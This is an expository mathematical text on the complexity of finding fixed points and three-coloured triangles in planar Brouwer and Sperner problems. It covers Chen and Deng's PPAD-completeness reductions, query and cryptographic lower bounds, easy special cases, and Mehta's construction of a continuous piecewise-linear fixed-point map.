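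In the coordinates of the triangle, vertex k is at (3, 18k + 3). To decode a three-coloured triangle, one only has to subtract 3 from the second coordinate of its corner of colour 2 and divide by 18. In the example with three vertices, the only solution is the triangle with corners (3,21), (3,20) and (4,20), which have colours 2, 0 and 1 respectively. Its corner of colour 2 gives (21 − 3)/18 = 1, the vertex at the end of the path.

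This proves that 2D-Sperner is PPAD-complete. So is 2D-Brouwer*, the version of 2D-Brouwer that asks for a three-coloured triangle, because the grid has the same diagonals.

### Step 3: from triangles to squares

Chen and Deng use another threefold refinement to get rid of three-coloured squares that contain no three-coloured triangle of the required kind. Suppose the corners of a unit square in the old grid have colours A (lower left), B (lower right), C (upper left) and D (upper right). In the new grid, 4 by 4 points take the place of the four corners:

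```
 C  C  D  D
 C  C  C  D
 A  B  B  B
 A  A  B  B
```

As a formula, write a point of the new grid as (3l + i, 3k + j), with i and j between 0 and 2. It gets the colour of one of three points of the old grid:

| Values of (i, j) | Old point that supplies the colour |
|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | (l, k) |
| (2,0), (1,1), (2,1) | (l + 1, k) |
| (0,2), (1,2), (2,2) | (l, k + 1) |

The 4 by 4 block contains nine small squares. Seven of them take their colours from at most two of the old corners, so they cannot have three colours. The other two are the left and right squares of the middle row. The left one takes its colours from A, B and C, and the right one from B, C and D. These triples are the corners of the two triangles formed by cutting the old square along the diagonal from upper left to lower right. The position of a three-coloured square in the new grid therefore identifies a three-coloured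 triangle in the old one.

The refinement works because it replaces each old point with a patch of nine new points, and the patches fit together like bricks in a wall. Each square of the new grid therefore meets at most three patches, whereas each square of the old grid had four points at its corners. Among the four patches that replace those corners, two diagonally opposite patches touch, which keeps the other two apart.

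The square that caused trouble in the previous section, with colour 1 at the lower left, 2 at the upper right and 0 at the other two corners, becomes

```
 0  0  2  2
 0  0  0  2
 1  0  0  0
 1  1  0  0
```

and the 1s and 2s no longer share a square.

The formula gives the point (0,1) colour 2, the colour of the old corner (0,0), but the boundary rule requires colour 1. Changing the point's colour to 1 creates no new solution. Adding rows and columns with the usual boundary colours and 0s elsewhere then brings the side length up to a power of two.

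The strips from Step 2 have three-coloured squares only at their ends, so the reduction would work for that colouring without the refinement. The refinement makes the reduction work for every colouring. A fast algorithm for 2D-Brouwer would therefore solve every instance of 2D-Brouwer*, so the square problem is no easier than the triangle problem.

The three steps show that 2D-Brouwer is PPAD-hard, and the walk through doors shows that it is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), by Chen, Deng and Teng, extends the result to grids of many other shapes, including ones with many dimensions and only eight points along each side.

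### Finding a particular endpoint

A drawback of the reconnection is that, when there are two or more paths, it can change which start is connected to which end. For example, let N = 4, with an edge from 0 to 2 and another from 1 to 3. The routes cross once, at (6,6), where the route from 0 arrives from below and the route from 1 arrives from the left. After the reconnection, the route from 0 turns right and ends at vertex 3, while the route from 1 turns upwards and ends at vertex 2. The drawing still has the same starts and ends as the graph.

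This does not affect PPAD-completeness, because the decoding step only has to produce some endpoint of the graph. It does matter for finding the endpoint connected to vertex 0, which is vertex 2 in the graph but vertex 3 in the drawing.

Papadimitriou gives a short proof that finding the endpoint connected to the known start is PSPACE-complete. A configuration of a computer is a complete record of its memory and its place in the program. Bennett proved that any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory has a reversible version, in which each configuration has at most one predecessor and at most one successor. The configurations of this version are the vertices of an End-of-Line graph, where S runs the computation one step forwards and P runs it one step back. The path from the initial configuration ends at the final one, which contains the answer. The graph may have many other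 endpoints, but they are unrelated to this computation.

Several well-known methods for computing equilibria follow a path of this sort. A homotopy method starts with a problem whose solution is obvious, gradually changes it into the problem of interest, and tracks the solution along the way. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) showed in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding the solution such a method would reach is PSPACE-complete, whether or not one follows the path.

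Their proof uses a three-dimensional cube and tubes like Papadimitriou's. The initial map F₀ has colour 0 throughout the interior and a single fixed point near one corner. The final map F₁ has the tubes of an End-of-Line graph, one of which begins at that corner. Well away from the tubes, F₀, F₁ and every intermediate map decrease all three coordinates, so none of them has a fixed point there. The moving fixed point therefore cannot jump between tubes, and must follow the tube where it started to the far end. Its final position gives the solution to the PSPACE-complete problem.

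Goldberg and colleagues extend this to two-player games. One of their results concerns the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which was meant to single out one equilibrium when a game has several. The procedure mixes the game with a simpler one in which each player has an obvious best strategy, then reduces the simpler game's weight to zero, though the weight may have to rise and fall exponentially many times along the way. Finding the equilibrium it selects is PSPACE-complete.

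The other main result is about the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for finding equilibria of two-player games. It can be described as giving a player a large bonus for one chosen strategy, then following the equilibrium as the bonus shrinks to zero. With n strategies per player, there are 2n choices of strategy, and these may lead to different equilibria, one of which might have been easy to find. To rule this out, Goldberg and colleagues put two copies of a hard game inside a larger one. At least one copy does not contain the strategy that receives the bonus, and the equilibrium reached in that copy encodes the answer. Savani and von Stengel had already shown that the algorithm can take exponentially many steps. The new result is that no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find any of the equilibria Lemke–Howson can reach, unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast algorithm.

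This proof could not use Chen and Deng's planar drawing. Goldberg explains in his survey that in two dimensions the moving fixed point would follow the reconnected strip and come out at the wrong endpoint, so the proof uses three dimensions, where no reconnection is necessary. Goldberg and colleagues left open whether it is also PSPACE-complete to solve the planar version, which is to find the specific triangle where the walk in the proof of Sperner's lemma ends.

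Goldberg's 2015 result about the walk on the 2D-Brouwer grid answered this question, since it carries over to 2D-Sperner. Asking for a particular solution does not always make a problem this hard. Goldberg notes that finding the alphabetically first solution has lower complexity than finding the one reached by path-following. It is essentially as hard as finding the alphabetically first satisfying assignment of a formula.

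## Evidence that the planar problem is hard

The completeness proof shows that 2D-Brouwer has a fast algorithm only if every problem in PPAD has one, but nobody has proved that PPAD contains a hard problem. People believe NP-complete problems are hard partly because thousands are known and nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of them, whereas Goldberg could count only a handful of PPAD-complete problems in 2011. Some of the other evidence is unconditional, but it only gives lower bounds on the number of grid points an algorithm must look at. The rest applies to algorithms that can read the circuit, but most of it depends on unproved assumptions from cryptography.

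### Halving a line and halving a square

On a line of 2ⁿ points whose ends have different colours, binary search finds two neighbours with different colours in n queries, because it can always keep a half whose ends differ.

In the plane, the winding number replaces the differing ends. To compute it for a region, we go once anticlockwise around the boundary and count each colour change from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0 as a third of a turn, and each reverse change as minus a third. The total is always a whole number. It equals the number of anticlockwise three-coloured triangles in the region minus the number of clockwise ones, because each inner edge belongs to two triangles that traverse it in opposite directions, so its two contributions cancel. A region with a nonzero winding number therefore contains a solution. The boundary rule of 2D-Brouwer makes the winding number of the whole grid 1.

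An algorithm can now query all the points in the middle column. The winding numbers of the two parts add up to that of the whole, so at least one is nonzero. The algorithm keeps that part, cuts it with a row, and continues until a single square is left.

Two queries are enough to find the solution in the 4 by 4 grid whose interior points all have colour 2. The colours in the second column from the left are 2, 2, 2, 0 from bottom to top. The colours around the part to its left go from 2 to 0 to 1 and back to 2, which is one full turn, while those around the part to its right go from 2 to 0 and back to 2 without making a full turn. Cutting the left part along the third row isolates the upper-left square, which contains the solution.

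Let N = 2ⁿ be the number of points along each side. The first cut takes about N queries, the next two take N/2 each, the next two N/4 each, and so on, for a total of about 3N. For n = 100 this is about 3.8 × 10³⁰ queries, compared with 100 on the line.

The algorithm has to read many points because it must read whole boundaries. Colouring a stretch of boundary 0, 1, 2, 0 instead of 0, 0, 0, 0 adds a full turn to the winding number, so two neighbouring points that the algorithm has not read can change the answer.

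### How many queries any algorithm needs

In the query model, also called the black-box model, an algorithm can ask for the colour of any point, and only the number of these queries is counted. Friedl, Ivanyos and colleagues, in *On the black-box complexity of Sperner's Lemma* (2005), used a halving method to solve planar Sperner with a number of queries proportional to N. Crescenzi and Silvestri had already proved that deterministic algorithms need on the order of N queries, so the bounds match up to a constant factor.

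For continuous maps, Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis had found matching upper and lower bounds in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* (1989). If F is a map in the plane and F(x) − x has Lipschitz constant M, finding a point that F moves by at most 2⁻ᵐ takes on the order of 2ᵐM evaluations of F, so each extra binary digit of accuracy doubles the number of evaluations. *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding a Tarski Fixed Point* (2024) credits Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis with the idea of building a hard function around a hidden walk.

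In *Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point* (2008), Chen and Deng turned this idea into a game. Alex hides a path in an m by m grid. The path starts at a known point and moves up or down one row at a time, with any amount of sideways movement in between. Bob has to find its end by naming points. Alex tells him whether each point is on the path and, if it is, shows him the whole path up to the next point.

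Despite this generous rule, Bob may need more than m/256 queries. Chen and Deng prove this by replacing Alex with Alice, who never chooses a path and answers so that many paths remain possible. After m/256 queries, most columns contain no queried point, so a path can run sideways along an empty row and then follow any of these columns. At that point, at least m²/8 endpoints are still consistent with Alice's answers.

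Chen and Deng apply the game to direction-preserving functions, a discrete counterpart of continuous maps. Such a function leaves each grid point in place or moves it one step along an axis, and it never moves neighbouring points in opposite directions. It has a fixed point if no step leaves the grid. For N > 96, finding a fixed point in the plane takes at least ½⌊(N − 1)/1024⌋ queries in the worst case, and 7N queries are always enough. In d dimensions both bounds grow like Nᵈ⁻¹, closing the gap between Nᵈ⁻² and Nᵈ that Hirsch and colleagues had left for three or more dimensions.

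Chen and Teng, in *Paths Beyond Local Search* (2007), proved that randomised algorithms also need a number of queries proportional to N in the plane, so random choices do not help much. They contrast this with local search, which seeks a point whose value is at least as high as its neighbours'. In three or more dimensions, a local search algorithm can save queries by sampling random points and climbing from the best one, which is probably close to the end of its path. A path to a fixed point has no such measure of progress, so finding a random point on it does not show how far away the end is.

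The exact rate is less clear for quantum algorithms. Chen, Sun and Teng proved in *Quantum Separation of Local Search and Fixed Point Computation* (2008) that planar Sperner takes at least on the order of √N quantum queries, improving on the lower bound of N^(1/4) by Friedl and colleagues. The general quantum search method needs about N queries in the plane, no fewer than halving does. Both √N and N are exponential in n.

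Asking many questions at once has a price too. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) studies algorithms that must submit their queries in k batches, for a constant k. In the plane, one batch requires about N² queries, two require N^(4/3) and three N^(8/7), whether or not the algorithm is randomised. With a number of batches proportional to log N, about N queries are enough. (*Hardness of Approximate Sperner and Applications to Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2024) carries an exponential query bound for planar Sperner over to cake cutting.)

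### When the algorithm can read the circuit

These bounds show that no algorithm can be fast if it only runs the colouring circuit and looks at its output, as the walk through doors and the halving method do. But an algorithm may also examine the circuit's gates. If the colouring contains a single strip and the circuit stores the coordinates of the strip's end as a constant, an algorithm that reads the gates can find the solution at once, while a black-box algorithm may need exponentially many queries.

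The same gap appears in the P versus NP question. Finding the only n-bit input on which a black box outputs 1 takes about 2ⁿ queries. This bound alone does not show that the problem is hard for circuits whose gates are visible. If it did, it would be an easy proof of P ≠ NP. In 2006, Chen and Deng cited the exponential query bounds as motivation for their completeness proof, but noted that the computational models are different.

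### Hardness from cryptography

A hard instance requires a circuit that remains difficult to understand even when every gate is visible, and cryptographers try to build such circuits. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen used one in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (2015). They assume that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which is a way of rewriting circuits so that, if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten circuit came from. They also assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Both must withstand attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time.

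The hard instances are based on a long path on which each vertex consists of a position and a secret tag. An obfuscated circuit checks the tag and, if it is correct, outputs the tag for the next position. Anyone can follow the path one step at a time, but jumping ahead would require a tag that the obfuscation hides.

In 2015, all known constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation relied on assumptions invented for the purpose. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) replaced them with four better-established ones, each of which must hold against subexponential-time attackers.

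Other proofs avoid obfuscation by using short proofs of correctness instead of secret tags. Each vertex on the path contains the state of a long computation after some number of steps, together with a short proof that this state is right. The successor circuit carries out one more step and updates the proof, so the end of the path contains the result of the computation. False proofs must be infeasible to find, since they could create endpoints that have nothing to do with the result. This approach has led to a series of results with different assumptions:

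- Choudhuri and colleagues (2019) assume that counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is hard on average. They also need a random oracle, an idealised random function that everyone can query.
- *PPAD Is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022), by Bitansky and colleagues, needs no oracle. It assumes that two problems are hard. Learning with errors (LWE) asks for the solution of a system of linear equations with small random errors, where all arithmetic is modulo a fixed number. Iterated squaring asks for the result of squaring a number many times modulo a composite, in far less time than doing the squarings one by one.
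- *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (2025) uses LWE without iterated squaring.

*No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) also cites *PPAD Hardness from SIS* (2026). The short integer solution problem (SIS) is to find a short whole-number solution to a system of linear equations modulo a fixed number. An algorithm for SIS would also break LWE, so the hardness of SIS is a weaker assumption than the hardness of LWE.

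These results concern average-case hardness, meaning that an efficient procedure generates End-of-Line instances that every polynomial-time algorithm usually fails to solve. Chen and Deng's reduction turns these instances into equally hard colouring circuits. The assumptions are unproved, but cryptographers have strong independent reasons to test LWE because much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on it. A fast algorithm for 2D-Brouwer would therefore have consequences far outside game theory.

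The evidence would be stronger if it assumed only one-way functions, the most basic object in cryptography. But one-way functions alone are not known to make any of the standard classes of total search problems hard, even in the worst case, according to *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026).

### A random oracle is enough

Fleming and colleagues proved in November 2026 that PPAD is hard on average in the random oracle model, with no further assumption. In this model, the circuits describing an instance and the algorithms trying to solve it can query the same random function. They construct a problem in PPAD whose instances have 2ⁿ random entries. Every solver that makes at most 2^(n^o(1)) queries succeeds with probability at most 2^(−n^c), for some constant c > 0. This query limit exceeds every polynomial in n, and the solver may do unlimited computation between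 queries.

The problem has a huge set of points and a fixed collection of groups, each with ℓ points. The oracle gives every point one of τ labels at random or leaves it blank. One special group is entirely blank, and the task is to find another group in which no label occurs exactly once.

A signed count shows that such a group exists. For each group, let cᵢ be the number of times label i occurs in it, and multiply the numbers 1 − cᵢ for all τ labels. The product is zero if and only if some label occurs exactly once. Each group has a fixed sign, chosen so that the signed products add up to zero however the points are labelled. The blank group contributes 1, so the others contribute −1 in total, and at least one of them has a non-zero product. This argument resembles the count of clockwise and anticlockwise triangles in a grid, and it places the problem in PPAD.

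Finding the group is hard because τ is between ℓ/4 and ℓ/2.6, so a random group almost always contains a label that occurs once. The groups also overlap so little that a limited number of queries can reveal a large share of the labels in only a few groups.

The earlier cryptographic proofs could not have given this result. They all produce instances in UEoPL, a subclass of PPAD in which, roughly, each vertex is labelled with its distance along the path and any evidence of another path counts as a solution. Fleming and colleagues show that a solver with unlimited computing power can solve UEoPL instances in this model with polynomially many queries. A hardness proof that uses UEoPL instances therefore needs an extra computational assumption, such as the one about counting satisfying assignments.

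A random function is one-way, but cryptographers cannot build public-key encryption from it in a black-box way. The theorem is thus a sign that PPAD could be hard even if public-key cryptography were impossible. It also applies to 2D-Brouwer, since Chen and Deng's colouring circuit only calls S and P and still works if they contain oracle gates. Replacing the oracle with a concrete hash function gives ordinary circuits, but there is no proof that the resulting instances are hard. Fleming and colleagues leave open whether a well-studied cryptographic assumption could replace the oracle, and note that black-box hardness does not in general carry over to circuits that the solver can read.

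### Restrictions that make the problem easy

The hardness disappears if the grid is written out in full, and halving then reads only about 3N of the N² entries.

The fixed point of a continuous map F is easy to approximate if F is contracting, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some constant c < 1. One can start anywhere in the square and apply F repeatedly. If c = 1/2, each application at least halves the distance to the fixed point, so a hundred applications bring the point to within about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of it. The method slows down as c approaches 1, but Chen and Deng mention other efficient algorithms for contracting maps, including one based on ellipsoids.

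Monotone maps on a grid are also easy in the plane. A map F is monotone if increasing the coordinates of x never decreases a coordinate of F(x), and Tarski's theorem guarantees that such a map from the grid to itself has a fixed point. (The map H that moves each point of a 2D-Brouwer grid by its direction vector has no fixed point, so it is never monotone.) Nested binary search finds one:

1. Fix the middle column and use binary search to find a point x in it whose second coordinate F leaves unchanged.
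2. If F does not decrease the first coordinate of x, then F(x) is at least x in both coordinates. By monotonicity, F maps the box of points above and to the right of x to itself, so that box contains a fixed point.
3. Otherwise, the same argument applies to the box below and to the left.
4. Repeat the procedure in the chosen box, which has about half as many columns.

Finding a Tarski fixed point in two dimensions takes on the order of (log N)² queries, or n² for N = 2ⁿ. *The Quantum Query Complexity of Finding a Tarski Fixed Point* (2026) shows that even quantum algorithms cannot improve on this rate, and that the same rate is optimal in three dimensions. Monotonicity is not enough to make the problem easy when the number of dimensions is part of the input. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (November 2026) shows that a polynomial-time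 algorithm for this general problem would break cryptographic assumptions.

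## Turning the colouring into a continuous function

2D-Brouwer colours discrete grid points, whereas equilibria, market prices and cake divisions vary continuously. To reduce 2D-Brouwer to problems about them, we first have to turn the colouring into a continuous map F from a square to itself whose fixed points all lie in three-coloured squares. Mehta found a fairly short way to do this.

The next reduction has to simulate F, so F should be built from simple operations. Mehta builds it as a piecewise-linear circuit, a network of gates on real numbers. A gate can add two numbers, multiply a number by a rational constant, or take the maximum of two numbers. These gates also give subtraction, by multiplying by −1 and adding, and the minimum, since min{x, y} = −max{−x, −y}. No gate multiplies two variables. Every function such a circuit computes is continuous and piecewise linear.

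The circuit for F receives the two coordinates of a point p in the square [0, 2ⁿ − 1]², whose integer points form the grid. The basic plan is to find the lower-left corner of the unit square that contains p, look up that corner's colour, and move p by the colour's direction vector. The colouring circuit takes the corner's coordinates in binary, so F first has to round the coordinates of p down and write the results as bits.

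### Extracting bits

To extract the bits of a number a between 0 and 2ⁿ, Mehta starts with x = a and goes through i = n − 1, n − 2, …, 0. At each step, the circuit computes

bᵢ = min{max{(x − 2ⁱ)L² + 1, 0}, 1}

and then replaces x with x − 2ⁱbᵢ. Here L is a power of two greater than 16. The formula describes a steep ramp. It gives 0 if x is at most 2ⁱ − 1/L², and 1 if x is at least 2ⁱ. In between, it rises in a straight line.

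With L = 32, the ramp is 1/1024 wide. This is what happens to the number 5.3 when n = 3:

| Value of the bit | x before | (x − 2ⁱ) × 1024 + 1 | bᵢ | x after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3 | 1332.2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | −715.8 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 308.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The bits 1, 0, 1 are the binary form of 5, as they should be. The number 3.9995 gives a worse result:

| Value of the bit | x before | (x − 2ⁱ) × 1024 + 1 | bᵢ | x after |
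|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9995 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 2.0475 |
| 2 | 2.0475 | 49.64 | 1 | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 0.0475 | −974.36 | 0 | 0.0475 |

The correct bits are 0, 1, 1. The first output is not a bit, and the last bit is also wrong, because the circuit subtracts 4 × 0.488 from x.

Mehta calls a number poorly positioned if it is less than 1/L² below a whole number, and a point poorly positioned if at least one of its coordinates is. The procedure extracts the correct bits from every other number. Suppose a is well positioned and has whole part a′. If a′ is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, the ramp formula gives at least 1 before clipping, so the first bit is correctly set to 1. If a′ is smaller, then a is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1/L², so the formula gives at most 0 before clipping and the first bit is correctly set to 0. The subtraction then leaves a number with the same fractional part, so the same argument applies to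 the next bit.

### Why poorly positioned points are unavoidable

No continuous formula avoids this problem. The bit of value 4 has to be 0 at 3 and 1 at 4, so a continuous function that computes it must equal 1/2 somewhere in between. A larger L makes the bad strips narrower but cannot remove them. The reduction also cannot assume that a solver will stay out of the strips, because the decoding step has to work for every fixed point.

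Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) faced the same difficulty in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, where the players' probabilities in a game carry out a computation. To extract bits, they use a comparator, a small part of the game with inputs a and b. At equilibrium it outputs 1 if a < b and 0 if a > b, but they call it brittle because its output can be anything if a = b.

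In the journal version, Daskalakis and colleagues show that a robust comparator, which would output 0 when a = b, cannot exist. If it did, we could fix b = 1 and add a part that forces a to equal the output. If a = 1, the output is 0, and if a < 1, the output is 1. In both cases a differs from the output, so the game has no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem.

### Running the colouring circuit on real numbers

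To simulate the colouring circuit, Mehta replaces "a AND b" with min{a, b}, "a OR b" with max{a, b}, and "NOT a" with 1 − a. The new gates match the old ones on the inputs 0 and 1. For a well-positioned point, the simulation therefore gives the correct bits Δ₁⁺, Δ₁⁻, Δ₂⁺ and Δ₂⁻, and so the correct direction vector (Δ₁⁺ − Δ₁⁻, Δ₂⁺ − Δ₂⁻).

If some inputs are not bits, every gate still outputs a number between 0 and 1, so both coordinates of the resulting vector are between −1 and 1. But the vector may have nothing to do with the colours nearby, because the usual laws of logic fail for numbers such as 1/2. For example, "b OR NOT b" is 1 and "b AND NOT b" is 0 when b is a bit, but both are 1/2 when b = 1/2.

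This can produce a false fixed point. Suppose that, in some region of the grid, the circuit computes Δ₁⁺ as "b OR NOT b" and Δ₁⁻ as "b AND NOT b", where b is the bit of value 4 in the first coordinate, and sets the other two outputs to 0. Every grid point in the region then has colour 1. But if the first coordinate of p is 4 − 1/2048, b evaluates to 1/2 and the vector is (0, 0). With only one evaluation of the circuit, p would be a fixed point even though all the surrounding grid points have colour 1.

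### Averaging over sixteen samples

The remedy is to evaluate the circuit at several points near p and take an average. Mehta uses the 16 points

p + (j − 1)(1/L, 1/L), for j = 1, …, 16,

which lie on a short diagonal line that starts at p. F extracts the bits of each sample, runs a separate copy of the colouring circuit on them, and moves p by the average of the 16 resulting vectors.

At most two of the samples are poorly positioned. The samples' first coordinates increase in steps of 1/L, and a bad strip is only 1/L² wide, so two samples cannot fall into the same strip. Two samples cannot fall into different strips either, because neighbouring strips are 1 − 1/L² apart, while the first coordinates of the first and last samples differ by only 15/L. The first coordinate is therefore poorly positioned in at most one sample, and the same holds for the second coordinate.

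Each coordinate also grows by less than 1 along the line, so it passes at most one whole number. Rounding the samples down therefore gives only corners of the unit square that contains p.

Now suppose that the 16 vectors add up to zero. At least 14 of them come from well-positioned samples. Let W₀, W₁ and W₂ be the numbers of well-positioned samples with colours 0, 1 and 2. Their vectors add up to (W₁ − W₀, W₂ − W₀). The other vectors, of which there are at most two, can contribute at most 2 to each coordinate, so W₁ − W₀ and W₂ − W₀ must both be between −2 and 2. This is impossible if a colour is missing:

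- If W₀ = 0, then W₁ + W₂ is at least 14, so one of the two differences is at least 7.
- If W₁ = 0, then the first difference is −W₀, so W₀ is at most 2. But then W₂ is at least 12, and the second difference is at least 10.
- If W₂ = 0, the same argument works with the coordinates swapped.

So all three colours occur, and the square that contains p is three-coloured.

For example, let p = (3.9995, 6.2) and L = 32. The first sample is p itself, which is poorly positioned. The other 15 samples round down to (4, 6). If that grid point has colour 1, the first coordinates of the 16 vectors add up to at least 15 − 1 = 14. F then moves p to the right by at least 14/16, whatever the circuit outputs for the first sample.

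The argument works with any number of samples from 9 up. Any weighted average of two different direction vectors has a coordinate of absolute value at least 1/3. With k samples and two colours, the sum of the well-positioned vectors therefore has a coordinate of absolute value at least (k − 2)/3, which is more than 2 if k is at least 9. Eight samples are too few for the argument, because four vectors for colour 1 and two for colour 0 add up to (2, −2), which two meaningless vectors (−1, 1) would cancel. With 16 samples, the average vector has a coordinate of absolute value at least 3/16 if a colour is missing.

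### From a lattice to a diagonal

The averaging idea comes from Daskalakis and colleagues, who used it to prove that finding a Nash equilibrium in a four-player game is PPAD-complete. They start from a three-dimensional problem with four colours. Around each point they place a fine cubic lattice of 41 × 41 × 41 = 68,921 samples. A coordinate close to a grid line can spoil a layer of 41² = 1,681 samples, so the three coordinates can spoil up to 5,043. At least 63,878 good samples remain, and their vectors can nearly cancel only if all four colours occur.

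Chen, Deng and Teng, in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, placed the samples along a diagonal instead of on a lattice. Every coordinate then changes from each sample to the next, so a coordinate can spoil only one sample rather than a whole layer. They needed this because their source problem has n dimensions with eight grid points along each side, and a lattice in n dimensions has exponentially many points. They take n³ samples, of which at most n are bad. For n = 100, that is a million samples with at most 100 bad ones, whereas a lattice with 41 points in each direction would have more than 10¹⁶¹ samples.

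Mehta's 16 samples are a planar version of this method. In the plane, a lattice would also work, since 41² copies of the colouring circuit are still a constant number, but the diagonal makes the circuit much smaller and the proof shorter. (Mackenzie and Suzuki manage with three samples in their work on cake cutting.)

The gates in both earlier proofs are slightly inaccurate because those proofs work with approximate equilibria. Their bad strips therefore extend to both sides of each grid line. Mehta's gates are exact, so her strips lie only on the lower side.

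### A fixed point on the 4 by 4 grid

The smallest interesting grid shows where the fixed points are. Take n = 2 and L = 32, and give all four interior points colour 0. Let X be the statement that the first coordinate is at least 1, which is the OR of its two bits, and let Y be the same for the second coordinate. A grid point has colour 2 if Y is false, colour 1 if Y is true and X is false, and colour 0 if both are true. The circuit can therefore compute

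- Δ₂⁺ as NOT Y,
- Δ₁⁺ as Y AND NOT X,
- Δ₁⁻ and Δ₂⁻ as X AND Y.

The point p = (1055/1536, 2591/3072), or about (0.687, 0.843), is a fixed point of F. Its samples are as follows:

| Samples | X | Y | Rounds down to | Vector for each sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | (0,0), colour 2 | (0, 1) |
| 6 | 0 | 2/3 | poorly positioned | (2/3, 1/3) |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 1 | (0,1), colour 1 | (1, 0) |
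| 11 | 1/3 | 1 | poorly positioned | (1/3, −1/3) |
| 12 to 16 | 1 | 1 | (1,1), colour 0 | (−1, −1) |

The first coordinates add up to 2/3 + 4 + 1/3 − 5 = 0, and the second coordinates to 5 + 1/3 − 1/3 − 5 = 0. Rounding p down gives (0,0), the lower-left corner of the only three-coloured square in this grid.

Every fixed point away from the boundary has at least one poorly positioned sample. If all 16 samples were well positioned, their vectors could cancel only if each colour occurred equally often, which is impossible because 16 is not divisible by 3. The averaging only ensures that one or two meaningless vectors cannot create a solution on their own, and does not keep solutions out of the bad strips.

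As the samples move up the diagonal, they round down first to the lower-left corner of the square, then to an adjacent corner, and finally to the upper-right corner. These three corners must have different colours if p is a fixed point. A three-coloured square whose lower-left and upper-right corners share a colour therefore contains no fixed point. The reduction still works, because it only has to turn fixed points into three-coloured squares, not the reverse. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that F has a fixed point.

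### The boundary

F has to map the square to itself, so the circuit's last step replaces any output coordinate below 0 with 0 and any above 2ⁿ − 1 with 2ⁿ − 1. This clipping could create false fixed points. For instance, if the average vector at a point on the right side pointed straight to the right, clipping would cancel the movement and leave the point where it was.

The boundary colours of 2D-Brouwer prevent this. The samples of a point on one of the sides all round down to grid points on the same side, where at most two colours occur. At least 14 samples are well positioned, which leaves these cases:

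- **Bottom side.** Every well-positioned sample has colour 2, so p moves up.
- **Left side, above the bottom.** The samples have colour 1 or 2. One of these colours occurs at least seven times, which is enough to outweigh two meaningless vectors, so p moves right or up.
- **Right side, above the bottom.** The samples have colour 0 or 2. If at least three have colour 0, p moves left. Otherwise at least 12 have colour 2, and p moves up.
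- **Top side.** The samples have colour 0 or 1. If at least three have colour 0, p moves down. Otherwise at least 12 have colour 1, and p moves right.

Clipping does not cancel any of these movements. On the left and right sides, for example, colour 2 occurs only if p is less than one unit above the bottom, so there is room to move up. F therefore has no fixed points on the boundary. Even with clipping, an interior point can be fixed only if the average vector is zero, in which case its square is three-coloured.

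### Two variables are enough

The finished circuit contains 16 copies of the colouring circuit, a number of gates proportional to n for extracting bits, and a constant number of other gates, so its size is polynomial. Rescaling the coordinates by a factor of 2ⁿ − 1 turns F into a map from the unit square to itself. To decode a fixed point, one reverses the scaling and rounds both coordinates down. The decoding can be exact because only the circuit for F has to be continuous.

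This proves that it is PPAD-hard to find a fixed point of a piecewise-linear circuit with two inputs and two outputs, a problem Mehta calls 2D-Linear-FIXP. The name comes from the class FIXP, which Etessami and Yannakakis introduced for problems of finding exact fixed points. FIXP circuits may also multiply two variables, and their fixed points can be irrational. For example, the only fixed point of 1 − x² between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2. Linear-FIXP is the part of the class that uses only piecewise-linear circuits, which always have a rational fixed point whose numerators and denominators have polynomially many digits.

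Etessami and Yannakakis proved that Linear-FIXP, with any number of variables, equals PPAD. The survey *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) covers this result. 2D-Linear-FIXP is therefore in PPAD, and Mehta's reduction shows that it is PPAD-complete. So a piecewise-linear fixed-point problem with a thousand variables reduces to one with two variables.

Binary search solves the one-variable problem in polynomial time. The fixed points have polynomially many digits, so polynomially many halvings are enough to find one exactly.

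The equality of Linear-FIXP and PPAD also helps to show that a problem is in PPAD. *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023) does this by expressing the solutions of an allocation problem as fixed points of a piecewise-linear circuit. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) makes such proofs easier by allowing circuits that only have to compute the right values at a fixed point.

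Using fewer types of gate helps in hardness proofs, since each type may need its own gadget in the target problem. *Consensus-Halving* (2020) shows that two types are enough, in addition to constants: addition and multiplication by a constant, both with their results clipped to the interval from −1 to 1. Clipping makes a separate maximum gate unnecessary. For example, adding −1 to x and then adding 1 gives max{x, 0}. If x is negative, the first sum is below −1 and is clipped to −1, so the final result is 0. If x is positive, the two additions cancel.

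### Approximate fixed points

A point is an approximate fixed point if F moves it by no more than a permitted error. Before rescaling, Mehta's map changes each coordinate by at most 1, which becomes 1/(2ⁿ − 1) in the unit square. Every point is therefore an approximate fixed point unless the permitted error is smaller than that. So in two dimensions, her proof shows that approximate fixed points are hard to find only for exponentially small errors.

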